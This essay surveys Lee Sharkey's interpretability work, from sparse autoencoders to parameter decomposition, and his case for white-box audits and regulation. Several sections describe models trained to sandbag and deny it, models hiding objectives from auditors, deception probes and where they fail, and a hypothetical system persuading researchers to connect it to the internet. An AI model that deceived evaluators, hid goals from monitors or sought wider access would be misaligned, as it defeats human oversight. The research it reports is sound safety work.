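# Lee Sharkey on what interpretability can do for AI safety and governance

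## Who is Lee Sharkey, and how did his work change from Conjecture to Apollo to Goodfire?

Lee Sharkey is an AI safety researcher who works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithms that neural networks learn. He was a research engineer at the company Conjecture, then co-founded Apollo Research in 2023 and was its chief strategy officer. Since 2025 he has been a principal investigator at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up. On the MATS page *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, where he invites junior researchers to work with him, he says he does this work because reverse engineering is one of the few ways to get assurance that very capable AI systems will behave safely in situations nobody has tried.

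A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called parameters, which are set during training. As it processes an input, it also computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out both kinds, but the numbers come without labels. Sharkey first tried to take apart the activations, but he has since changed his mind and now works on the parameters.

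### Conjecture: superposition and sparse autoencoders

The neuron, a unit whose activation is a single number, is the natural place to start reading activations. Early interpretability researchers looked up which inputs made each neuron fire. This worked well for some neurons, but others fired for unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

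The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network overlaps concepts so that it can represent more of them than it has neurons. Each concept gets a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but five concepts can share it if their directions fan out like the spokes of a wheel. The overlap causes interference, since activity along one direction looks a little like activity along its neighbours. This interference stays low as long as few of the concepts appear in the same input. Each neuron in such a network helps represent several concepts, so it appears to have several functions.

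In 2022 Elhage and colleagues studied superposition closely in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and researchers began looking for a practical remedy. The remedy was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), a blog post on the history of the field, Sharkey credits it to a 2022 report by him and his colleagues and to two papers from 2023.

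The autoencoder receives the activations of one layer, say 768 numbers, and converts them into a much longer list of coefficients, one for each dictionary item. A penalty during training pushes nearly all the coefficients to zero, and the autoencoder has to rebuild the original 768 numbers from the few that remain. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the way to do this with the fewest nonzero coefficients is to give each concept its own dictionary item. A researcher can then read off which concepts are active on a given input. Neuroscientists had been using the same mathematics since the 1990s. At Conjecture, Sharkey wanted to use the autoencoder to undo superposition, so that researchers would again have units with one meaning each.

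### Apollo Research: looking for deception

Sharkey launched Apollo Research in May 2023 with Marius Hobbhahn and several others. In a 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution, *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, he said its aim was to detect, and ideally mitigate, deceptive behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. Behavioural evaluations, which judge a system only by its outputs, are one way to look for deception, but a deceptive system produces misleading outputs. Sharkey's team instead worked on ways to "read the thoughts, so to speak" of a system, which might let researchers catch deception without relying on its outputs. He also co-wrote a framework for AI auditing in 2023 and published a research agenda called *Sparsify* in 2024.

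Meanwhile, Sharkey and his colleagues were finding problems with sparse autoencoders. One of their 2024 posts describes how the sparsity penalty makes the nonzero coefficients too small. Another reports that dictionary items are not "atomic", because a second autoencoder can break them down into smaller ones.

By June 2025 he thought the problems amounted to what the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a crisis. In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* he divides the field's history into two waves. Researchers in the first, from about 2012 to 2021, studied neurons and ran into serious trouble with those that had several meanings. The second wave began in 2022 with sparse dictionaries and had now run into its own anomalies. One is that nobody had a satisfactory definition of a "feature", which is what the dictionaries are supposed to contain. Another is feature splitting, in which a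 broad item tends to break up into several narrower ones when the autoencoder has a bigger dictionary. The concepts a researcher finds in a network therefore depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. In Sharkey's account, a 2025 paper by Smith and colleagues finally brought on the crisis. It was one of several papers that reported mixed results from attempts to put dictionaries to practical use.

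Sharkey calls the post "vague and handwavy" and grants that good work continued within the second wave, so the "crisis" is one participant's reading of the mood. His underlying argument is more precise, and he explained it best in his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, with an example about pictures of cats. A network's activations might differ slightly depending on the cat's position. Someone who looks closely enough at the data can find two groups of activations, and a dictionary can give each group its own item. But the network may not use the difference. If everything it computes afterward is the same for both groups, it has one cat variable, and the second exists only in the dictionary. Sharkey says that telling these cases apart requires looking at what the network computes with its activations, which means putting computations first and representations second.

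This is a good argument against treating a dictionary as a list of the network's own concepts, but it is weaker against more modest uses. An item that reliably activates for cats in one position still detects cats in that position, whatever the network does with the information.

### The move to Goodfire

Sharkey says he left Apollo because it decided to double down on evaluations. This left his interpretability team "a bit in the lurch", though by his account everyone agreed with the decision. Some months earlier he had introduced Tom McGrath to Eric Ho, and the two had gone on to found Goodfire, so he knew the company well. Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq moved to Goodfire with him, and the three continued the research they had begun at Apollo. In the interview he said he still supported Apollo's work and remained somewhat involved there.

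The move also took the team from a philanthropically funded organisation to a company with investors. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, drew this contrast, citing the $50 million Goodfire had raised and the computing power the research would need, and Sharkey fully agreed. Goodfire announced another funding round in February 2026, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* has since reported talks with OpenAI about a possible acquisition or partnership.

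### Parameter decomposition

The research they took with them is parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters into simple components that sum to the original, with only a few needed for any one input. Sharkey's motivating example is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. Some part of the parameters must hold that fact. If an input has nothing to do with the sky, it should be possible to delete ("ablate") that part without changing the output. A part that behaves like this is a candidate for what he calls a mechanism.

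Since there are infinitely many ways to write one list of numbers as a sum of others, the method needs rules for choosing among them. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives three, which Sharkey repeats in his post. The components must be *faithful*, meaning that they add up to the network's actual parameters. They must be *minimal*, meaning that reproducing the network's behaviour on any given input takes as few of them as possible. And they must be *simple*, meaning that each contains as little computational machinery as possible. Without the last rule, the whole network would count as a single component, which would be faithful but explain nothing. Together, the rules express the idea that the best account of a network is the shortest description of how it works across its training data.

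In theory, this solves the cat problem. Sharkey now defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism, so if one mechanism handles cats in both positions, there is one cat feature. The approach should also stop feature splitting. A dictionary can grow without limit, but a set of parameters can be divided only so finely when the parts must add up to a fixed total.

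Putting parameter decomposition into practice has taken three attempts. The first, the attribution-based version from January 2025, used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to an output. It needed a lot of computation, because every component was as large as the network itself, and it worked only with carefully chosen settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced the second version in June. This version cut each matrix of parameters into much smaller pieces, trained an auxiliary network to predict which pieces matter for a given input, and checked the predictions by ablating the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts.

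Each piece is a "rank-one" matrix, which makes it easy to interpret. It is the product of two vectors, U·Vᵀ, and the pieces add up to the full matrix W. The vector V picks out one direction in the incoming activations, and U is the direction of the piece's output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can include mechanisms that work on concepts in superposition.

The third version, from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), replaces part of the random ablation with an adversarial search for the combination of ablations that does the most damage. Sharkey is the last of eight authors on the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It also adds a fourth requirement, that any set of components that includes the important ones must be enough to reproduce the output. The paper explains why with a deliberately silly decomposition that has one component for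 every item in the training data. Each component gives the right output on its own item and is declared unimportant everywhere else. Switching on only the "important" component would reproduce the network perfectly, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that has nothing to do with how the network works. It fails when the supposedly unimportant components can stay on in arbitrary combinations, because they interfere with one another.

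### The 2026 experiment

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves on a public collection of text. About 28 million of the parameters are outside the tables that convert between words and vectors, and the method left those tables alone. The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, and about 205 of those, or roughly 2%, mattered at any given position in a text. When the researchers varied the room from half to four times the original 38,912 pieces, the number in use hardly changed, whereas dictionary methods run on the same model did show splitting. This is the best evidence so far that Sharkey's theoretical answer to the problem works in a real language model, though a small one.

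People can interpret many of the pieces. One responds to the word "it", another to forms of "to be" and similar verbs. In a test where a language model has to pick the odd one out among text samples, the pieces scored about as well as the items found by standard dictionary methods, once the researchers had filtered out very weak activity. The method also worked on attention layers, which carry information from one word to another. Dictionary methods have had difficulty there because a single function can be spread over several "heads" working in parallel. With this method, one pair of pieces accounted for attention to the preceding few words across several heads.

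In the sentence "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces of the model that would still produce "her", and found six. These form two pathways, one that carries forward the information that "princess" is female and another that registers that a pronoun often follows a verb like "lost". With only those six pieces switched on, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. But it fell below 0.0005 when they used an adversarial search to choose which of the other pieces to switch back on, and how far. A set that holds up much better under such a search has 150 pieces. The six pieces were therefore enough to produce "her" but badly incomplete as an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on "circuits" in neural networks has the same fault, since few researchers test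 their circuits this way.

They also edited the model by hand, changing the output direction of one piece so that every emoticon would come out as a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects, and they call their edit a cherry-picked example.

The paper describes other limits. The model is small, and with only the pieces marked as important switched on, it predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. That is less bad than it sounds, since an earlier attempt to replace a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder recovered 10%, though the two models are so different that the comparison is loose. Poor robustness is a more serious problem. After 20 steps of adversarial search, the decomposed model's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.83 on a scale where zero means identical,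 and after 320 steps they diverge by 40.2, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. The paper does not treat complete robustness as desirable, but it gives no satisfying answer to how much is enough, which it acknowledges. Finally, its diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a given input but not the function that connects them, so nobody could run the diagram in place of the model.

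### Has anyone scaled it up?

When its developers announced the method, they judged it more or less ready for models that people care about. Sharkey's team has not yet published a full decomposition of anything larger than the four-layer model. In July 2026, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) still described that model as the largest that anyone had fully decomposed by these methods. The paper proposed a version that reduces the computation by looking only for the mechanisms behind a chosen set of inputs and grouping everything else into one catch-all component. Applied to web-styling code in the four-layer model, this version needed about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition.

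They then tried it on a twelve-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word tables. The targets were two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They swapped the output directions of a few pieces, which made the model import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np" with almost no effect on other text. The decomposition's training doesn't reward successful swaps, so swapping is a stricter test than deletion. However, Vigouroux and Sharkey say the target was an easy one, and a twelve-layer model is tiny by commercial standards.

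Outside researchers have had less success with larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran the adversarial method on one matrix from each of three models and tested the results with an odd-one-out task in which guessing scores 0.20.

| Model | Adversarial method | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters) | 0.20 | 0.62 |
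| Qwen-3-8B (8 billion parameters) | 0.22 | 0.57 |

These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and it is hard to tune a rival's system well. Still, scores on the two larger models stayed near chance even when they applied the more lenient filter that Sharkey's team had used. They attribute this to the adversarial method learning largely from changes in the model's final output, which give a weak signal for a matrix deep in a large network. They instead train each matrix on its own immediate output, and have decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small this way.

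The comparison is limited, though, because Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components sum to the original parameters and survive arbitrary ablation, having found that these did not help. Sharkey's team relies on those requirements to exclude invented components. A decomposition can be easy to read without accurately describing the network, and the odd-one-out test measures only readability.

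According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, parameter decomposition has scaled to models of about 100 million parameters. Researchers have already published sparse dictionaries for models ten to a thousand times larger.

### Doubts about the starting point

Some researchers, including Sharkey's Goodfire colleague Cammarata, now question whether networks needed so much untangling. Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. In the image model that supplied much of that evidence, almost no neurons in the last layer made sense. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of them do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons in language models add to the output rather than what activates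 them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. If it holds, sparse autoencoders lose much of their original purpose, and researchers would have to justify parameter decomposition mainly by what it finds across many neurons or attention heads at once.

Sharkey has a different doubt, about what kind of description to look for. On the MATS page, which he wrote after the adversarial version had appeared, he notes that sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition both look for the shortest description of a network, but says of his team, "we are not yet confident that we have the right 'type of description'." The 2026 paper explains why. The method limits the number and complexity of the parameter pieces used on each input, but this is only a proxy for finding a short description of the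 computation those pieces carry out. Sharkey suspects that part of the answer lies in manifolds, smooth shapes that activations trace out. For instance, some networks arrange the days of the week in a circle, so that the same rotation turns each day into the next. Describing the circle and the rotation is shorter than describing seven separate days.

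## Why does he think that testing behaviour is not enough to show a model is safe?

Developers and outside evaluators usually rely on behavioural evaluations to judge a new AI system. Sharkey thinks these are worth running, but he objects to treating a clean result as proof of safety. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), which he wrote with Ní Ghuidhir and six other colleagues at Apollo, sets out most of the argument, and he has added to it since.

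### What a clean result leaves open

A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do under any circumstances, whether or not a test has revealed it. One success shows that a system has a capability, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one, because the system might have succeeded with a better prompt, a few worked examples or another tool. In the 2023 paper's example, GPT-4 might be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself but could do it by finding a calculator on the web.

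Evaluators can narrow this gap by trying harder to draw out a model's capabilities. The paper suggests fine-tuning the model (training it further) and using its performance afterwards as a rough upper limit on what clever prompting could achieve. If the model still fails at a task after being trained on it, it probably lacks the capability. Sharkey and his co-authors claim only that behavioural tests cannot show this conclusively, so this part of the argument is weaker in practice than it first sounds.

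Propensities are harder to test. A propensity is a system's tendency to do one thing rather than another it is equally able to do. GPT-3.5 could produce harmful content, as people showed by "jailbreaking" it with carefully written prompts, but it usually refused. An evaluator can show that a model is able to do something dangerous by finding one setting in which it does, but showing that it tends not to requires testing it in every possible setting, or at least a representative sample, and the number of settings is enormous.

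If a model behaves well in 10,000 independent tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than about three times in 10,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could therefore still misbehave about 300 times a day. Even that estimate holds only if the tests resemble the requests, and people use new systems in ways that no tester thought of.

Running more tests helps with all of this, but it helps much less if the system can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The 2023 paper warns that strategic deception could make other evaluations useless. A model might "sandbag", for instance, by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous skills. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Cooney, Africa and Irving describe a harmless example they built at the UK's AI Security Institute. They trained a model to do badly on maths questions in English but normally in any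 other language, and to deny this when asked. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have underestimated its ability, and asking the model would not have helped. Testing it in French would have revealed the difference, so behavioural tests can still catch a deceptive model if the evaluator thinks of the right one.

### The pathogen example

Sharkey proposes instead to learn which algorithms a system has and use them to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. In the 2023 paper's example, an auditor examines a system's internals and finds that it has no knowledge of dangerous pathogens. The auditor could then predict, without trying every possible way of asking, that the system could not explain how to make a bioweapon.

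A network has a finite number of parameters, whereas the list of possible prompts is practically endless, so an auditor could in principle examine every parameter but not every prompt. Finding a component that stores facts about anthrax would prove that the model has that knowledge, but failing to find one proves little if part of the network remains unexplained. Until someone has explained the whole network, showing that a model lacks some knowledge is as hard with interpretability as it is with behavioural testing.

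*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) makes this condition explicit in a later version of the example. The paper is a review by more than two dozen researchers and does not necessarily reflect the views of any one of them. It argues that if researchers could identify all of a network's components, even basic descriptions might show that none has to do with bioweapons, and the model would then "probably" be unable to give instructions. Researchers call this goal enumerative safety. It is a long way off, since even the small language model that Sharkey's team decomposed in 2026 does things that the decomposition fails to reproduce.

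The auditor would also need the right descriptions of the model's components. Much of what a person needs to know to make a pathogen is ordinary microbiology and laboratory technique, which a useful model ought to have. Even if no component were labelled "bioweapons", the auditor would have to show that the model could not combine harmless pieces of knowledge into dangerous instructions, which depends on its reasoning as well as its stored knowledge. The review acknowledges that knowledge and capabilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms that are hard to isolate.

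Finally, the model may not need to have stored the knowledge. The 2023 paper points out that a model with no hacking skills can learn them from software documentation in its prompt or from a database it searches. A model that knows nothing about pathogens could read about them in the same way. The paper defines absolute capabilities to include whatever a system could do with any tools and resources, so under that definition a lack of knowledge does not establish a lack of capability. The auditor's finding supports only the narrower prediction that the model cannot supply the instructions from its current parameters. That prediction is still useful, because it means someone would have to bring the dangerous information to the model. But the auditor would have to check again after further training and whenever the developer changed the prompt or the database.

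In 2023 Sharkey and his co-authors called interpretability a field "in its infancy" whose methods seemed inadequate for making confident claims about how a model would behave outside a test. They used the pathogen example to describe what they hoped the field could do once it matured.

### Watching for deception

A less ambitious use of interpretability is to look for signs of deception while a system runs. Sharkey warned in 2022 that a misaligned AI would have reason to make its thoughts hard to read. But he writes on the MATS page in 2026 that for dangerous capabilities like deception, understanding what AI systems are thinking is "likely one of the few ways" to get assurance when the stakes are high.

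In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sharkey suggested that a monitor should raise an alarm whenever a network uses its function for deception, whatever the situation. A network may have one such function that it uses in many situations. But a model hiding an illegal trade has very different inputs from one hiding its skill at maths, so their activations may point in different directions. As with the cat pictures, a sparse autoencoder could give each situation its own dictionary item, and a monitor that watched one item would miss the others.

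He gave a further reason in episode 41 of the podcast AXRP (2025), when the host asked what his methods might eventually do for a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o3. He argued that parameters determine how a network generalises to new inputs, so a researcher who finds a deception mechanism in the parameters should be able to make more robust claims about it than one who has studied only activations. Both arguments are about what parameter decomposition might do, but the worked examples that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026 concern pronouns and closing brackets.

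*Open Problems* sets a lower standard for monitoring. It may be hard to tell a component that recognises deception from one that causes it, but a detector that responds to both will still catch the components that cause it, along with some false alarms. The review also describes "mechanistic anomaly detection", in which a monitor flags an action because an unusual internal process produced it, even if nobody can say what that process does. This requires a reliable way of dividing a network into mechanisms, but not a description of each one.

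Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which is easier for a monitor to read than activations. This is useful only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Sharkey said on AXRP that he did not know how anyone could claim to have made written reasoning more faithful without a way to measure it, and that understanding the model's internals is "maybe one way". Behavioural tests can partly measure faithfulness. If a researcher plants a hint that changes the answer, and the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left something out. But such a test can only expose omissions. Sharkey's point is a good one when the goal is to show that the reasoning leaves out nothing important, because that again requires proving an absence.

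### How well do deception detectors work?

The simplest detector that uses a model's internals is a linear probe, a classifier that computes a score from a weighted sum of activations. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo published the best-known study of using probes to detect strategic deception in 2025, but Sharkey was not an author.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Apollo team trained its probe. The researchers gave a model simple factual statements, each paired once with an instruction to pretend to be honest and once with an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the model's activations which instruction it had received. The researchers left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) of each statement so that the probe could not just learn whether the statement was true. They then tested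 the probe on more realistic deception, including concealed insider trading and sandbagging. It scored above 0.96 on AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

The study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies in a roleplaying test while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of the average score of each response. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

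Apollo's type of probe did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden behaviours and kept only the cases in which a model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, on which guessing scores 0.5. Apollo's type of probe scored 0.85 on models told to lie but 0.52 on those that had learned to lie in training. Their own new probe, which reads the activations while the model answers the question "did you lie?", scored 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the cases were chosen using that reasoning. Cooney and colleagues concluded that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

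Later in 2026 Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI got much better results with more data and larger probes. For *Telling FIBS*, they collected 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the speaker had reason to think false, and trained probes that could read several layers and many tokens at once. One test used agents that had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions, and they cost far less to run. This supports using probes, but the action-only monitor did nearly as well, so it also supports judging a system by what it does.

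Another of their experiments fits Sharkey's argument better. Two models deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has it, so the same denial is a lie from one model and true from the other, and nobody could tell which from the transcripts. The probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of about 0.91. However, a much simpler method did equally well. The researchers asked each model whether it had told the truth and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie, which also gave a median of 0.91. This method uses information that is missing from the model's words, but it does not require looking deep inside the network.

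A probe can also have a high AUROC and still perform poorly at the thresholds a monitor would need in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe for falsified statements had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at a rate of 1%.

### Mechanism or correlate?

None of these studies identifies a mechanism of deception. The probes are classifiers that detect patterns correlated with deception. *Open Problems* warns that a probe can work well on activations that have no causal connection to the output. It recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening in the network. In *AgentDecept*, the deceptive agents were Gemini models, but the researchers got the activations by replaying the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash.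 The probe therefore detected GLM's internal response to Gemini's deception, and could not have detected the mechanism that produced the lie. The matching denials in *Telling FIBS* are stronger evidence, because the signal there must come from the lying model, but it could still be a by-product of the lie.

Deceptive behaviour doesn't prove that a model aims to mislead, either. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it will trade and deny it, though nothing in it aims to mislead anyone. Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of language models found some deceptive-looking behaviour without the mechanism that others had proposed for it. In other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly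 a model favoured a deceptive answer. This is causal evidence that some deception depends on whom it would fool, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network are responsible.

Sharkey's idea of a single deception function also remains untested. Natarajan and colleagues tried many probes on ten sets of deceptive responses and found no good universal detector. The best single probe had an average AUROC of 0.721, and choosing the best probe for each set after the fact raised the average to 0.797. Sharkey expected deception to look different in different situations, so the result fits his view that monitoring one direction is not enough. But it would fit equally well if there were no common function, in which case a monitor would need to account for several mechanisms.

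Another result from Hollinsworth and colleagues shows why the difference between a correlate and a mechanism matters to an auditor. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to treat free-tier users normally. The probe caught 94% of the false denials, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, when the prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer. It flagged only 2%, no more than chance, when the prompt identified a free customer. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when talking to a free customer. The parameters responsible for the steering are the same for every user, but a probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces. An auditor who never posed as an enterprise customer would therefore have missed the goal, just as with a behavioural test.

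## What does he want auditors and regulators to be able to do?

An outside auditor can run a probe, or look for the mechanism behind it, only if the developer gives access to the model's internals. In 2023 developers mostly let auditors send prompts and read the answers. Sharkey's policy work argues for wider access, and for regulators who can act on what auditors find. Most of that work is in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, which Sharkey and colleagues published in November 2023. He conceived the paper, wrote the first draft of every section and did the final editing, so it reflects his own views more closely than most of his joint work does.

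### Working backwards from harm

The framework starts with an AI system's effects on the world and traces their causes. The immediate cause is the system's behaviour, which depends partly on its capabilities and propensities and partly on its *available affordances*. These are the resources and opportunities for influencing the world that its surroundings give it, such as an internet connection or a large number of users.

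Sharkey and colleagues use affordances to distinguish several kinds of capability. A system's *contextual capabilities* are what it can do right now. Its *reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with further affordances that it can obtain from its current situation. In the six-digit addition example, adding the numbers is not a contextual capability for GPT-4, but it is a reachable one as long as the system has a web browser. Without the browser, it is no longer reachable, though it remains an absolute capability.

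This means a system can become more dangerous without any change to its parameters. One of the paper's main recommendations is therefore that auditors review every decision to expand a system's affordances, for example by adding a tool or opening it to more users. The authors consider the distinction between training and deployment only a rough guide to risk, because a chatbot that learns from live conversations can affect people during training.

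Limiting affordances also becomes less reliable as systems become more capable. The paper describes a hypothetical dangerous system whose only contact with the outside world is a terminal that researchers use. It can do little at first, but its reachable capabilities are large if it can persuade the researchers to connect it to the internet.

The system's *mechanistic structure*, meaning the algorithms it implements, is further back in the chain and determines its capabilities and propensities. The system acquires this structure through learning, which the developer shapes by choosing the computing power, training data and design of the training run. Security and deployment decisions affect which affordances the system gets, and the institutions around the developer influence all of these choices. Computing power gives only a rough idea of what a system will be able to do, so an auditor who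 could read its mechanistic structure would have a much better basis for prediction.

The paper proposes five kinds of audit to cover the chain:

- *AI system evaluations* examine capabilities and propensities, and should come to include mechanistic structure.
- *Training design audits* review the data, computing power and methods a developer plans to use.
- *Deployment audits* check that the developer does not deliberately give a system excessive affordances.
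- *Security audits* check that it does not gain them through theft, leaks or its own escape.
- *Governance audits* examine the organisations that make these decisions.

### Access before the methods are ready

The paper makes three recommendations about mechanistic structure. Developers and auditors should not overstate what behavioural tests alone can guarantee. Evaluators should add interpretability to their tests of capabilities and propensities as soon as possible. Developers should also create structured access, which lets outside auditors study a model without being able to copy or release it.

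Sharkey and his co-authors wanted developers to provide this access without waiting for better interpretability methods, because outside researchers need it to develop those methods and try them on the most capable models. This is a reasonable case for research access, but it does not give regulators a test that a model could pass or fail. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 review, lists turning technical progress into useful policy tools among the field's unsolved problems.

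### Permission to train

The paper also proposes giving regulators much more power by requiring developers to register certain training runs in advance and get them approved. The rule would apply to highly capable systems trained with a lot of "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) and to systems with large affordances. Regulators, auditors and the developer would each assess the risks, and a publicly accountable institution would decide whether the run could go ahead. It might first require the developer to train and audit a smaller system.

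Sharkey and colleagues also want evaluations to have enforceable consequences, such as a pause in training or a ban on deployment. They suggest writing some of these into the training code, so that a run stops automatically after a worrying result. They see "little purpose" in testing for dangerous abilities without planning such consequences, since drawing them out creates its own risks. Auditors of future, more powerful systems would need certification to run such tests, and could report the results to a regulator without necessarily telling the developer or other scientists.

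The proposals also include military-grade security, tracking of every copy of a highly capable model, and review of capabilities research before publication, modelled on nuclear technology. Sharkey and his co-authors list nationalising and internationalising AI development as options for further study. They acknowledge that they put safety ahead of cost, political viability and current technical barriers, but they believe that all the regulations they propose could and should be put into practice.

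The paper is least clear about the standard of proof for releasing a model's parameters. In one place it recommends that developers keep them private unless they can demonstrate that release is safe, but in another they need only show that the risks are "sufficiently small". No current method can prove that a dangerous capability is absent, so the stricter standard would probably require a regulator to keep every highly capable model closed. The looser standard would let the regulator accept imperfect evidence, but the regulator would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the paper doesn't give a figure.

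### How much access does an auditor need?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. Sharkey is one of more than twenty authors, so the paper's claims belong to the group.

| Level | What the auditor can see | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Behavioural tests |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | More precise behavioural tests |
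| White-box | Parameters, activations and gradients | Guided searches for failures, fine-tuning and interpretability |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Review of how the developer made the model, and better-targeted tests |

Gradients measure how a model's output would change if something earlier in the computation changed slightly. With them, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a harmful answer more likely, whereas someone with only black-box access has to search by trial and error for a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose a failure that no tester has found a prompt for, or fine-tune the model to see whether safety training has hidden an ability without removing it.

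None of these techniques requires explaining the whole network, so auditors could make good use of white-box access even if reverse engineering never works on large models. This makes the case for white-box access stronger than the case for relying on interpretability.

Developers can object that anyone who downloads a model's parameters can leak them, and a thief could then run the model without safeguards. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need a copy of the model to do white-box experiments. They describe "de facto" white-box access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and auditors run experiments through an interface that returns only the results. Auditors can also work at the developer's premises, under contracts that penalise disclosure.

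These safeguards involve trade-offs. An auditor who can run any computation and take away any result might be able to reconstruct part of the model, so the developer has to restrict which results the auditor can keep. The auditor has to trust that the model behind the interface is the one the developer really uses. Trade secrets are harder to protect than parameters, because an auditor who has read a training recipe cannot forget it. Their protection is mainly legal, as it is when accountants read a company's private books.

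Developers also have to pay for interfaces, computing time and staff to help the auditors. The 2024 paper partly answers this concern, because gradient-based searches can find failures more efficiently than blind guessing. But hosting an audit still costs money, and the 2023 paper deliberately gives such costs little weight.

### The auditing game

Anthropic ran an experiment in 2025 that compared auditors with different access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have the secret aim of pleasing "reward models", the automated graders that developers use in training, even when the graders' preferences were wrong. The researchers made up 52 such preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, and trained the model on invented documents about them. Further training taught it to exploit many of these preferences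 while concealing its aim.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read answers, did not find it.

This is good evidence that auditors do better with more than black-box access, but much weaker evidence that interpretability helps them. The three successful teams had both the parameters and the training data, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Sparse autoencoders did help point towards the objective. But the training data contained documents describing the preferences the model had learned to exploit, and a team could find them by searching for the right words. A developer that gave a model a bad objective by accident would probably have no such documents. The researchers later tried eight auditing techniques themselves,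 but they already knew the objective, which makes clues easier to recognise.

### What auditors can see in late 2026

Outside evaluators have much better access now than in 2023. Early in 2026, the nonprofit evaluator METR examined developers' most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The developers also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI, and decided how much of it METR could publish. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

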